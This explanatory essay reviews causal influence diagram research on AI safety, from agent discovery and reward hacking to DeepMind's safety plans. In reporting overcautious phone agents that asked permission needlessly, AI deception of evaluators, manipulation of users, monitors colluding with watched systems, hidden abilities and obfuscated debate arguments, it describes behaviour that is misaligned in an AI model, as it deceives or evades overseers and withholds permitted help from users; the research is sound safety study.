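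Two further experiments show which variable the mouse values for its own sake. In one, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adapt to the ice, which shows that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. The utility has no effects to remove, so the same test leaves the mouse's response to q unchanged. In the other, the mouse lands on a random square whatever it chooses. Its policy then stops responding to q, which shows that it had been adapting because its choice had consequences.

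An arrow is called terminal if it remains when the first variable's effects are removed but disappears when the second variable's effects are removed. Such an arrow runs from a utility's mechanism to a decision's mechanism. In this example the only terminal arrow runs from q to the policy, so D is the decision, U is the utility and X is an ordinary variable. The experiments have recovered the original diagram without anyone marking the agent in advance.

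### Where the test fails

Kenton and colleagues proved that this procedure finds the correct diagram under five assumptions. Among other things, every agent must respond optimally to every change and always break ties in the same way. The experimenter must also be able to make any variable depend on its parents in any way, and the agents must know about these changes. A programmer could arrange this for a simulated mouse but could hardly do so for a recommender with millions of users. The researchers worked through their examples on paper and didn't test the procedure on trained AI systems.

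The procedure gives the wrong answer for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), one of the frameworks in the 2019 comparison. The human and the robot have the same utility, so the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This omits CIRL's main feature, which is that only the human knows what that utility is.

The results also depend on which variables the researcher includes. If the cheese were missing from the causal model, the mouse would seem to value being on the right for its own sake. Similarly, an evaluator who leaves out a language model's final goal could wrongly conclude that the language model values a grader's approval for its own sake.

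A more serious problem concerned the working group's own remedy for manipulative recommenders, which was to reward clicks predicted from a user's original opinions. Suppose the predictor learns from past click records, and the users in the stadium example stop reacting to polarizing posts. After retraining, the predictor would score such posts lower and the recommender would stop showing them. The recommender's policy therefore adapts to how its posts change people's opinions, although the ordinary diagram has no path from later opinions to reward. If the predictor really held opinions fixed, the policy would not adapt in this way. Both systems fit the same ordinary diagram, and only the mechanized graph distinguishes them.

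Kenton and colleagues wrote that this example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis" and its applications. They concluded that the analysis is reliable only if no mechanism other than the agents' policies has incoming arrows. The 2021 criteria are still valid theorems, but anyone applying them to a trained predictor or reward model must also check this condition.

### Games between agents

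Mechanized graphs came from a parallel project on systems with several agents. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) gave Koller and Milch's multi-agent diagrams a causal interpretation and called the result causal games. The mechanism nodes show whose policy depends on whose. Because a game can have several equilibria, a typical question is whether an intervention would raise a given agent's payoff in all of them.

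In *Causality*, Hammond, Everitt and colleagues (2023) give the example of Mr. Jones, who waters his lawn more often when he has just sown new grass. Birds want to eat the seeds, but from a distance they can see only the sprinkler. In the diagram, the only path from the sprinkler to the birds' food runs through their decision to land. This shows that the birds care about the sprinkler only as a sign of seeds, which a game tree would leave implicit in its payoffs.

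Causal games also distinguish interventions that agents know about when they choose their policies from those they don't. If someone moves the cheese to the left without the mouse knowing, the mouse still goes right and gets the cheese 30 percent of the time. If the mouse has learned about the change, it goes left and gets the cheese 70 percent of the time. The same distinction matters in AI safety when someone modifies a helper system that checks another system's work, since the system being checked may behave differently if it knows about the change. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) later showed how to build every causal intervention in such games from a small set of basic ones.

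This gave the group a way to describe systems like actor-critic, but no replacement for the single-agent incentive criteria. In 2023, Everitt, Fox and colleagues still listed general criteria for problems with several decisions and agents as future work.

### The five posts

The Causal Incentives Working Group's *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* is a sequence of blog posts from 2023. Tom Everitt wrote the introduction with Ryan Carey, James Fox, Lewis Hammond, Matt MacDermott, Rhys Ward, Shreshth Malik and Sebastian Benthall, and some of them wrote the later posts with other members of the group. The group wanted to explain its work to researchers from different backgrounds and persuade some of them to help build a formal theory of safe AGI.

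In the introduction, Everitt, Hammond and colleagues give three reasons for studying agency. Artificial agents may be the main existential danger from AGI, because a misaligned agent, unlike an asteroid heading for Earth, might resist correction. People also need to preserve their own agency as they delegate more decisions to machines. And some artificial agents might eventually deserve moral consideration. The researchers hoped to answer questions including how to recognize an agent, when a language model becomes one, and when a group of agents becomes a larger agent.

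The second post explains causal models, from simple graphs to causal games. The third describes agency as a matter of degree along at least eight dimensions:

- how many options a system has
- how much it influences the world
- how quickly it adapts
- how effectively it adapts
- how many changes in its environment it can adapt to
- how many different goals it can take on
- how consistently its decisions serve the same goal
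- how far it acts to preserve itself

On this view, the Go program AlphaGo is more consistent than a human but has far fewer options. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that designers might get most of the benefits of AI from systems that have some of these properties but not others. Navigation systems, for example, are somewhat goal-directed but do not act to preserve themselves. The post gives no way to combine the dimensions into one measure.

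The fourth post restates the 2021 incentive concepts and their limits, and the fifth is about reward hacking. The group had also promised to cover generalization, fairness and corrigibility, but published no posts on them, though the incentives post discusses fairness in passing. A conference tutorial on 31 July 2023 included all three topics, with slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*.

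The fifth post ends by announcing another post on misgeneralization, in which a system learns the wrong goal from correct rewards. A reader later commented, "There is no next post." Everitt replied that the post had been delayed and that its content would come largely from a paper about robust agents and causal models.

### The argument for causal foundations

The posts don't set out their central argument as a list of premises, but one can reconstruct it as follows:

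1. Judging whether an AI system is safe requires concepts such as agency, intent, harm, deception and fairness.
2. These concepts are causal.
3. Applying them precisely therefore requires a causal model of the system and its surroundings.
4. Researchers can obtain such models and use them to find dangers and design safer systems.
5. Causal models are therefore a foundation for safe AGI.

The first premise is hard to dispute for the dangers that concerned the group. Someone who worries that a chatbot will deceive people needs some account of deception, even an informal one.

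Everitt and colleagues support the second premise one concept at a time. A system is an agent if its goals cause its behavior, and intent concerns the reasons that caused an action. Harm, manipulation and deception concern effects on a person's well-being, actions or beliefs, and people usually consider them intentional. Fairness concerns how a decision responds to attributes such as race or gender. Statistics alone are not enough to identify these causes and effects. For example, if people who talk to a chatbot tend to hold a false belief, the chatbot may have caused the belief, or people who already held it may be more likely to use the chatbot.

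These concepts may not be entirely causal. Everitt, posting as tom4everitt, was unsure whether preferences and goals are inherently causal, so he left them off the list, although the group's definition of agency mentions goals.

Manipulation raises a similar difficulty. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective*, by Ward, Everitt and colleagues, treats manipulation as intentional, covert influence. A reader objected that nobody could say objectively which influence is covert, since almost anything could appeal to someone's biases. The reader proposed defining manipulation as influence that gets past the boundary between a person and the environment without the person letting it in. Everitt replied that covert influence is roughly influence that bypasses rational deliberation. He doubted that the boundary would help, because all information reaches people through their eyes and ears, and it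 is hard to define a boundary that stops only the covert kind. Both proposals rely on an account of good reasoning or consent that a causal graph doesn't supply.

The third premise has some mathematical support. According to Everitt and colleagues, a result by Miller and others shows that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model, but the group had not established this for every kind of incentive.

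In the comments on *Causality*, a reader objected that someone has to choose the variables, and that an AI system might divide up the world differently from people. In the reader's example, a sprinkler should run whenever there is a violet cube on the lawn. A person puts down a cube painted with a fine mixture of red and blue, which looks violet to them but not to the sprinkler's sensor, and the grass dies. Everitt agreed that causal claims depend on the choice of variables. He thought this was usually manageable if people test their sensors, but could be a problem with superintelligent systems. He added that ordinary language has the same problem, and that the group mostly used causality "as a descriptive language" for talking precisely about AI systems.

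This claim is more modest than the argument's conclusion. A precise language can show that two people disagree about a variable or have left out an arrow, but describing a dangerous system correctly doesn't make it safe.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Hammond and colleagues say that harm, intent and fairness all depend on counterfactuals, but acknowledge that the exact relationships needed to answer counterfactual questions are often hard to determine. *Discovering Agents* had also shown that one accurate diagram could fit both a recommender that adapts to users' changing opinions and one that doesn't. Path-specific objectives are evidence that causal analysis can lead to a new design, but using them on a real site requires the same kind of knowledge of causal relationships. The argument therefore gives good reasons to describe safety problems causally, but only limited reasons to expect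 this to solve them.

### How little remained of the framework comparison

The introduction names four earlier results as part of the group's vision: *Discovering Agents*, causal games, the 2021 incentive criteria and path-specific objectives. It doesn't mention the 2019 comparison of safety frameworks, which is one of 19 topics on the tutorial's closing slide. The slide lists the comparison as a way to get from a real system to a causal model, separately from the topics on predicting an agent's behavior and improving its objectives.

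The post on reward hacking comes closest to continuing the comparison. Ward and colleagues use diagrams to examine four ways of stopping an AI system from influencing people to give it better feedback.

| Proposal | What it adds | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Scalable oversight | A helper agent advises the person giving feedback | An incentive to deceive both the person and the helper |
| Interpretability | The person sees an interpretation of the network's internal workings | An incentive to deceive the person and disguise those workings |
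| Impact measures | A penalty for changing the person's preferences from a baseline | An incentive to prevent the person from developing new interests |
| Path-specific objectives | An objective that ignores effects through the person's preferences | Echo chambers that form as a side effect |

Scalable oversight includes debate and iterated distillation and amplification, both of which appeared in the 2019 paper. Drawing the helper as an agent, which that paper sometimes avoided, also raises the possibility that the two systems could manipulate the person together.

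The arrows don't determine whether the helper and the learning system will cooperate in this way. Ward and colleagues point out that cooperation may depend on how each system makes decisions. A helper that considers only the effects of its present advice has a reason to criticize the other system. But if it considers how its whole policy shapes the other system's policy, it may find that cooperation benefits both.

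The new definition of agency also clarified the analysis of interpretability. When a diagram includes both the network's internal activity and the system's outward behavior, the internal activity is the decision. If people gave different feedback, training would change the network's weights and internal activity, but the way behavior follows from that activity would stay the same. The system could therefore have an incentive to make its own processing misleading, which would be easy to miss in a diagram that treated only its outputs as decisions.

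### Why robust agents need causal models

Richens and Everitt published the paper that was to supply the missing post, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, in 2024. They asked whether an AI system can handle changed conditions without learning about cause and effect. Large models seemed able to adapt to many new tasks, although nobody had built them to reason causally. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that performs well under a large enough set of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

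The earlier sprinkler and lawn example can illustrate the proof. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. Suppose an agent that cannot see the lawn, but knows about anything people have done to it, bets on whether the grass is healthy. An observer who doesn't know the probabilities can work them out by watching the agent's bets.

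Suppose someone turns the sprinkler on and then, with probability m, replaces the lawn with dead grass. If the chance of healthy grass with the sprinkler on is h, the agent should bet on healthy grass as long as h × (1 − m) is above ½. The observer raises m gradually and sees the agent change its bet at m = 4/9. This gives

h × (1 − 4/9) = ½, so h = 0.9.

With the sprinkler off, the observer mixes in healthy grass instead and finds that the probability of healthy grass is 0.1. If nobody touches the sprinkler or the lawn, the agent is indifferent, so the overall chance of healthy grass is ½. The sprinkler must therefore be on half the time.

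The bets also show the direction of causation. An agent that thought the grass controlled the sprinkler would have no reason to change its bet when someone turned the sprinkler on, so it would do worse than an agent with the right model.

Richens and Everitt extended this reasoning to almost all decision problems of a certain kind, except those with very finely balanced probabilities. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model may miss weak causal links, and its error grows in proportion to the agent's shortfall. They also showed that someone with an accurate causal model can find the best policy for any goal that depends on the model's variables. Training a system to be robust at one task could therefore give it the knowledge to pursue many other goals.

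The theorem also implies that an agent can't generalize to every change if its training data don't reveal the causal structure. In the tutorial, Carey and colleagues used this to explain why the video-game agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. Its training data could not show whether the coin or the location produced the reward.

### The limits of the 2024 theorem

The agent must perform well after any local change to any variable in the environment, including variables it cannot see. A local change sets or shifts a variable regardless of the others' values. Few real systems have faced a range of changes close to this, although an agent that handles a smaller range may still have part of the model.

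Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent knows what has changed. This strengthens the result because it makes the agent's task easier. If the agent needs a causal model even then, it also needs one when it has to discover the change itself.

The theorem applies only if the agent's decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter to its utility. For example, it covers a stock forecaster only if the forecasts don't move the market. This condition also excludes Markov decision processes, and therefore all seven acting systems in the 2019 comparison. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove the condition, which they used mainly to simplify the proofs.

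They also argued that the theorem answers doubts about whether causal safety methods are practical. Methods based on formal definitions of harm, intent or deception need causal models that people find hard to build, but a sufficiently capable agent must already have one, and people can extract it. This gives only limited support to the fourth premise of the sequence's argument, because extracting the model takes a large number of experiments on a very capable agent, and the model would still not be enough to answer the counterfactual questions on which many of the definitions depend.

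### World models in agents that act

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents whose actions do change their environment. They define a world model as the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. The agent receives a goal, which can be a series of steps, such as repairing a machine through a fixed series of actions, or a choice between alternatives, such as repairing the machine or fetching an engineer. It can handle goals of up to n steps, and its failure rate δ means it succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

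To extract the model, the researchers give the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. Its first action shows which way it expects to be more likely to succeed. For instance, a robot might have to make a machine jam either at most 20 times in 100 attempts or more than 20 times. By varying the number and watching for the point where the robot changes its choice, an observer can estimate how often the machine jams. If the true probability of some transition is P, the error of the estimate is at most

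√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an agent with a failure rate of 10 percent, the formula gives the following limits:

| Steps the agent can handle | Largest error when P = 0.5 | Largest error when P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model. But even with 101 steps, the possible error for a one-in-a-hundred event is larger than the probability itself, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a competent agent knows about rare accidents, which often matter most for safety.

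Richens and colleagues also found that their algorithms could recover accurate models from agents that strongly violated the theorem's assumptions about competence. In their experiments, the average error fell at about the rate the theory predicts as agents learned to achieve longer goals. The researchers also proved that no one can extract a useful world model from the policy of an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action, even if that policy is optimal.

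The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can observe it completely and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent's policy is deterministic. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation, stochastic policies, and less general agents.

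Both theorems show that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct a model, so an evaluator could learn what a system believes about the world from experiments on its behavior, without reading its weights. These experiments would not by themselves reveal what the system wants, because the experimenter supplies the goals. The theorems also don't show where in a neural network the model is or whether the network uses it to plan.

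### Do language models use all their abilities?

The sequence had asked whether researchers could measure goal-directedness in language models. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, defined it as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. This separates it from ability, since a weak model can be fully goal-directed if it does its best. Their measure is

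(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance).

A score of 1 means the model uses its relevant abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. In an invented example, random towers of blocks average 15 centimeters, a model that used its measuring skills fully would average 17, and the model actually averages 16.5. It gains 1.5 of the possible 2 centimeters over chance, so its score is 0.75.

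The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percent of the block's height. There were four tasks:

- measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them
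- given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible
- also build the towers, with a 20 percent chance that a random action replaces the chosen one and a 20 percent chance of a distracting passage from Wikipedia
- do all of this without being told the heights

Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers first tested abilities such as measuring a single block, then ran 10,000 simulations to estimate how well a model with those abilities could do on the whole task.

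Most models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed. Both seemed to fall somewhat short when they had to gather information, but the difference was too small to be sure of. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task, although the same models measured more carefully when it was the whole task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat.

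Everitt and colleagues found that scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from plain task performance. But the measure depends on how well the smaller tests reveal a model's abilities. A model that made half an effort on every test could appear less able than it is and still get a high score. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which often invented the environment's replies, so the results don't cover the kind of model that later became standard for long tasks.

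The mouse experiment in *Discovering Agents* identifies a system's goal by changing the consequences of its actions, whereas the block tests assign a goal and measure how fully the model pursues it. A high score could therefore come from a model whose goal is to build towers or from one that builds them as a means to another goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good performance becomes weaker evidence of alignment as systems become more capable, because behaving well may be useful to a misaligned system.

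### Groups of agents and DeepMind's 2026 account

Some researchers later studied whether several agents can count as a single agent. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) are concerned that simple agents might accidentally form a collective agent with abilities and goals that none of them has individually. They judge this by the group's behavior, asking when its joint actions can be treated as rational and goal-directed. A similar problem had come up with comprehensive AI services in the 2019 comparison.

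In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar described DeepMind's recent work in this area under the heading "Causal Alignment". The work focuses on how much experiments can reveal about an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. They cite the theorem about general agents and the methods for evaluating goal-directedness in language models, and hope to develop both into a theory of "behavioural interpretability" with practical tools for AI agents. They don't mention influence diagrams or the comparison of safety frameworks.

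## Who used the diagrams to judge proposals, and who did not

In 2021, two years after the comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues hoped that a precise, widely applicable language would make reasoning about incentives clearer and help researchers accumulate knowledge about designing powerful AI systems. How far this happened depends on what counts as using the diagrams, which could mean citing the work, drawing a proposal in the notation, deriving a result from the drawing, or relying on that result when deciding how to build or release a real system.

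### Citations and outside drawings

Machine learning researchers could easily come across the incentive concepts. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey of that field, has a section on agent incentives that follows the working group's papers. The section summarizes the concepts but doesn't use them to judge a safety proposal.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AGI, omits the 2019 comparison from its list of earlier surveys of AGI safety. The list does include the prose review that Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote in 2018. Everitt, Krakovna and Legg, three of the comparison's four authors, also co-wrote the plan.

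In their 2021 report, Everitt and colleagues gave three examples of other research groups that had used the diagrams to analyze safety proposals, much as the researchers did in 2019. One group analyzed whether "unambitious" agents have an incentive to break out of the box that confines them. Another explained uninfluenceable reward learning and clarified its desirable properties. The third developed a way to make agents indifferent to human intervention, a description that fits Holtman's work. These examples are the best evidence that the method spread as intended, though all three concerned idealized agents, not systems that people were using.

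The notation also put safety researchers in touch with statisticians and helped the group find methods, a separate benefit from comparing safety proposals. A reader of the 2021 report pointed the group to two medical papers about policies that work only along some causal paths. The group replied that one looked relevant to its current work and called this "the benefit of speaking the same language". The next year, Farquhar and colleagues published path-specific objectives, citing medical research from 2018 that had already optimized treatment policies for path-specific effects, though with much simpler graphs and stronger assumptions.

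### An agent that draws its own diagram

Later researchers outside the group used the diagrams for other purposes. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), Hahm, Jin and three colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, had language models draw diagrams of their own tasks.

Their method has three steps. First, the model reads the task and the list of available actions, then builds a diagram using functions based on PyCID, the working group's software. A function checks the diagram for loops and disconnected parts. Second, the program converts the diagram into a written list of nodes and arrows and adds it to the model's prompt, along with instructions to find the node that matches the current stage and to consider how to act more safely and helpfully. Third, after each action, the model may revise the diagram to include new information.

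For example, a coding agent has to decide whether to run a script. Its diagram has arrows from the script and the decision to two utilities, helpfulness and safety. Running a script that leaks user data lowers safety, so the agent has a stated reason to refuse.

Hahm and colleagues tested the method on RedCode-Exec, a collection of 4,050 cases in which an agent should refuse harmful code. They compared it with a prompt that tells the agent to put safety first and look for risks.

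| Model | Refusals, safety prompt | Refusals, diagram | Successful attacks, safety prompt | Successful attacks, diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 47% | 54% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 26% | 48% | 46% | 34% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42% | 51% | 43% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 22% | 35% | 60% | 52% |

The diagrams helped every model, but at least a third of the attacks still succeeded. In a separate test of agents that operate a mobile phone, the Claude agent refused 86 percent of high-risk tasks. The safety prompt in that test already told the agent to write down possible risks before acting, so the improvement didn't come just from thinking about safety. It is harder to tell from this comparison whether the improvement came from the arrows or whether a plain list of likely consequences would work as well.

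The added caution led some agents to complete up to 14 percent fewer of the harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked permission before reading text messages, even when the user had told them to look something up in one.

None of the three steps uses d-separation or the incentive criteria. The diagram is structured text that prompts a model to consider consequences, which the model then evaluates using its own judgment. This is a practical use of the notation, but the diagram describes a task, such as running a script, rather than a proposal for making AI safe. The models in the experiment are about two years old, and newer ones may need less prompting.

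### A version for economists

In *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), Sebastian Benthall and Alan Lujan extended the group's models to study the economics of computing systems. Benthall is only partly an outsider, since he helped write the introduction to the 2023 causal foundations sequence. Lujan works at Johns Hopkins University.

Their models add limits on what an agent may choose, and inputs whose probabilities the modeler can leave open. These additions make it possible to build a large model from smaller ones. In a standard economic example, a consumer chooses how much to spend in each of two periods:

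savings = bank balance + first income − first spending

second balance = savings × (1 + interest rate).

Someone with a balance of 10 and an income of 5 who spends 9 saves 6, which becomes 6.3 at 5 percent interest. Because savings are the only link between the periods, one can work out the best second-period choice for every level of savings, then use the results to solve the first period. Benthall and Lujan show that dividing a problem in this way makes it faster to solve.

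They also let a model represent how an agent forms memories, and how limited memory hurts its performance. This addresses a weakness of the 2019 diagrams, in which agents make the best possible use of what they know. But Benthall and Lujan have other applications in mind, such as simulating the effects of public policy on the digital economy. They mention reward tampering, recommender systems and deception only as earlier uses of the models they build on.

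### A result about honest answers

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent example of deriving a safety result from the diagrams. Three of its five authors, Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt and Jon Richens, had worked with the Causal Incentives Working Group. The other two are Korbinian Friedl, of the London School of Economics, and Paul Rapoport.

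They study how to train an AI system to report what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. In their main example, a system reads weather reports that give temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody has measured whether the sun was shining, although sunshine affects the measurements. The diagram has arrows from sunshine to the measurements but none from sunshine to the reward, because developers can't reward a correct answer about sunshine without knowing what it is.

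They might hope that a system trained on questions they can check will also answer the others honestly. The difficulty is that two kinds of system can give the same answers during training:

honest system: gives the answer it considers most probable, given what it observes

evaluation simulator: gives the answer the evaluator would consider most probable, given what the evaluator observes.

Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 pieces of code as working or faulty and gets every label right. An honest system that can recognize all the faults scores 1,000, and so does a system that predicts the engineer's labels, so the training scores give no reason to prefer one to the other. Both systems then receive 100 new pieces of code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system labels all 100 as faulty, while the system that predicts the engineer's labels marks them all as working.

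Friedl and colleagues prove this in general. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable systems may produce the simulator. If the evaluator does make mistakes in training, and the system can learn their pattern, training favors the simulator. For example, if the engineer predictably mislabels ten of the 1,000 pieces, the honest system scores 990 and the simulator scores 1,000.

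This result is close to the purpose of the 2019 comparison because it shows a limit of a whole class of training methods without examining their algorithms. The researchers say it also applies to systems that aren't agents, such as the "Scientist AI" that Bengio and others proposed in 2025. It shows that feedback on behavior cannot guarantee honesty, not that dishonesty is likely. A method that also examined a system's internal workings might distinguish honest systems from dishonest ones.

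The diagrams show precisely what the evaluator can see and how the system's beliefs may differ from the truth. The proof depends less on following arrows than on the existence of two goals that fit the same training data. Paul Christiano and others had described the simulator informally in 2021, so the formal work again explained a known danger more exactly. The theorem assumes that the developers and the system think about the world in terms of the same variables. The researchers offer no solution of their own.

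### How close the diagrams came to real decisions

By 2024, Carey could list several attempts to make the incentive concepts practical. Farquhar and others had used path-specific objectives in a simulated recommender system. Ward and others had turned the instrumental control incentive into a behavioral test and applied it to language models. Other researchers had proposed using that concept to measure manipulation, and another group had suggested using incentive concepts in safety audits. Carey called this a partial success because the works were relatively few and nobody yet knew how well they would turn out.

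Carey was more positive about using the concepts to organize research, and counted that goal as achieved. The best example was the 2022 work on path-specific objectives, which united several existing remedies. By Carey's standard, the diagrams helped researchers judge proposals, but mostly ones that members of the group had chosen to examine.

In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, three leaders of DeepMind's safety work, called causal incentives a "long-running stream of research". They wrote that it continued to inform safety measures that manage an agent's incentives, such as process supervision, which rewards the steps of an agent's work and not only the result. MONA, published the following January, fits this description. Their statement shows that the ideas influenced the design of new methods, but it doesn't connect them to a decision about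 a particular product.

### How DeepMind judged proposals in 2025

In the 2025 plan, Shah and colleagues chose among many of the same ideas diagrammed in the 2019 paper, including debate and learning from human feedback, but they used different criteria. They thought it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, so they preferred measures that developers could quickly add to existing training methods, and they prioritized areas with experimental support.

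The main question about proposals that limit how hard an agent optimizes was how much they would reduce its performance. One such proposal, the quantilizer, chooses at random from the best few percent of the available actions. Suppose an agent has 100 plans, and the one with the highest reward is a hack. An ordinary agent always chooses the hack, while a quantilizer that picks from the top ten chooses it a tenth of the time. But if the best plan were honest, the quantilizer would also miss it nine times out of ten. Shah and colleagues rejected the approach because they expected it to reduce performance too much.

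A causal influence diagram would not have helped with this choice. The quantilizer and the ordinary agent have the same information, possible actions and reward, so their diagrams have the same arrows. They differ only in how they choose a policy, and the graphical criteria assume that every agent chooses an optimal one. Another idea in the plan, asking an agent to write out its reasoning, can also be hard to assess with a diagram. The assessment depends mainly on whether the written reasoning reflects how the system reached its answer, and drawing an arrow would assume that it does.

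The plan relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, to decide whether a finished system is safe enough. It outlines four kinds of safety case.

| Argument | Evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The system is unable to cause severe harm | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Systems may soon be too capable, or may hide their abilities |
| Safeguards would catch harmful actions | A red team tries to get harmful outputs past them | AI monitors might cooperate with the system they watch |
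| Training gives the system no reason to pursue bad goals | Analysis of the training process | The system may meet situations that training didn't cover |
| The system's internal workings show that it is safe | Interpretability research | Researchers are far from being able to do this |

Incentive diagrams would fit most naturally into the argument about training. Shah and colleagues say that showing that a training process doesn't encourage dangerous goals could considerably increase confidence in the resulting system, though it might not be enough by itself. They list this among the more speculative future possibilities, and the section on safety cases contains no incentive diagram.

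They also explain why it is difficult to count the removal of an incentive as evidence. Their example is myopic optimization, the approach behind MONA. It is most useful against problems that nobody would notice, which also makes it hard to show that it has helped. An experimenter can measure its effect in a small test environment where the hack is known in advance. In a real system, finding no hacks could mean that the method worked, that there was nothing to prevent, or that the hacks went unnoticed.

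The argument from safeguards avoids this difficulty by assuming the worst about the system's goals. An incentive analysis of the household robot that could hide dirt under a rug is used to work out whether the robot gains by hiding it. In a control evaluation, a red team instead prompts or trains the robot to hide as much dirt as possible, and the developers measure how much gets past their checks. They don't need to know whether the robot would have hidden anything on its own. If inspectors find the dirt in 99 of 100 attempts, others can examine that figure and try to reproduce it. However, the figure's reliability depends on the red team's skill, and a more capable robot might find a hiding place the team hadn't considered.

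The plan also leaves out some research areas, such as agent foundations (the theoretical study of agents), because they are not yet mature enough for its authors to be confident that they will help. The authors say they would gladly include such areas if there were enough evidence of their usefulness. Much of the causal group's work after 2022 has aims similar to those of agent foundations, although the plan doesn't classify it this way.

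### What experiments revealed about debate

The 2019 diagram of debate, in which two systems argue before a judge, didn't specify how the judge decides. Researchers could learn this from an experiment.

By 2024, DeepMind could run debates between language models with other language models as judges. Shah and colleagues reported that the results were worse than expected. In some tests, the debaters had information that the judge lacked, and theory suggested that debate should work almost as well as giving the judge all the information. It worked much less well. Weak judges who had the same information as the debaters did no better with a debate than without one. There was also little evidence that stronger debaters made judges much more accurate.

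The researchers thought that the debaters' arguments were quite good but that the models were poor judges, so their next step was to train better judges. The diagram had left this part of the proposal unspecified. The researchers didn't train the debaters to win, however, so the tests could not show how the incentive to persuade a judge would affect the arguments.

DeepMind continued its theoretical work alongside such tests. In their July 2026 summary, Shah and Farquhar describe a new form of debate designed for the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide the error in one of them, where an honest opponent cannot find it. In the new version, the opponent gives a probability for each claim, and the dishonest debater must say which probability is wrong. The dishonest debater can't, because the argument is too obscure for them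 as well. This work produced a procedure that engineers could try to build, which comparing existing proposals does not do by itself.

### DeepMind's priorities in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Shah and colleagues listed three "big bets" from the previous year and a half: helping people supervise systems more capable than themselves, testing whether models have dangerous abilities, and interpreting models' internal workings. Their summary covered causal research separately. The team was also revising its overall plan, because the three bets did not form a systematic way of dealing with risk. The 2019 comparison had tried to give a systematic overview, but the revised plan, published in 2025, organized its proposals by type of risk and line of defense.

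Shah and Farquhar wrote that by July 2026 the team was focusing more on "landing things in production". Its work included monitoring models' written reasoning, adding misuse detectors to Gemini, and building monitors for AI agents that Google uses internally. The team had previously avoided working on the safety of current Gemini models because they seemed poor guides to future dangers. It now thought current models resembled the systems that might speed up AI research closely enough for the lessons to carry over. In their summary, Shah and Farquhar don't credit any of this work to causal analysis.

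Its account of how DeepMind assesses severe risks gives the same impression. The safety report on Gemini 3 Pro drew on tests of whether the model could act undetected and understand its own situation, research into whether people can follow its reasoning, and evaluations of manipulation and cyberattacks. These all concern what a particular model can do or what people can see it doing, whereas an incentive diagram would show what its training gives it an incentive to do.

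Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which covers the wider field, also treats the causal work as a small part of DeepMind's activity. It names the Causal Incentives Working Group among DeepMind's safety teams but gives it no entry of its own among theoretical research programs. It lists the group's tests of goal-directedness under capability evaluations and a paper on multi-agent influence diagrams under theory for aligning several AI systems. The reviewers say they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry, so the classification is a rough guide to the program's visibility, not a judgment of its quality.

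### Missing causal knowledge

Carey asked why only a handful of practical studies had followed, and gave a lack of causal knowledge as one likely reason. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users, a designer needs to know either how the system represents the manipulation or how users' preferences would develop without manipulation. Most advanced AI systems don't contain an explicit causal model, and data about users can be expensive.

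Carey also pointed out that a redesigned system may perform worse than the original. In the stadium example, the safer recommender got a quarter fewer clicks. A company would have to pay to collect the data, accept the lower performance, and still be unsure whether the diagram was right.

The record fits this explanation fairly well. The method has been easiest to apply where somebody built the environment or controls the relevant arrow in the diagram. Farquhar and others tested path-specific objectives in a simulation whose rules they knew. MONA's designers could decide whether to let approval depend on later outcomes, so they didn't have to discover that part of the diagram.

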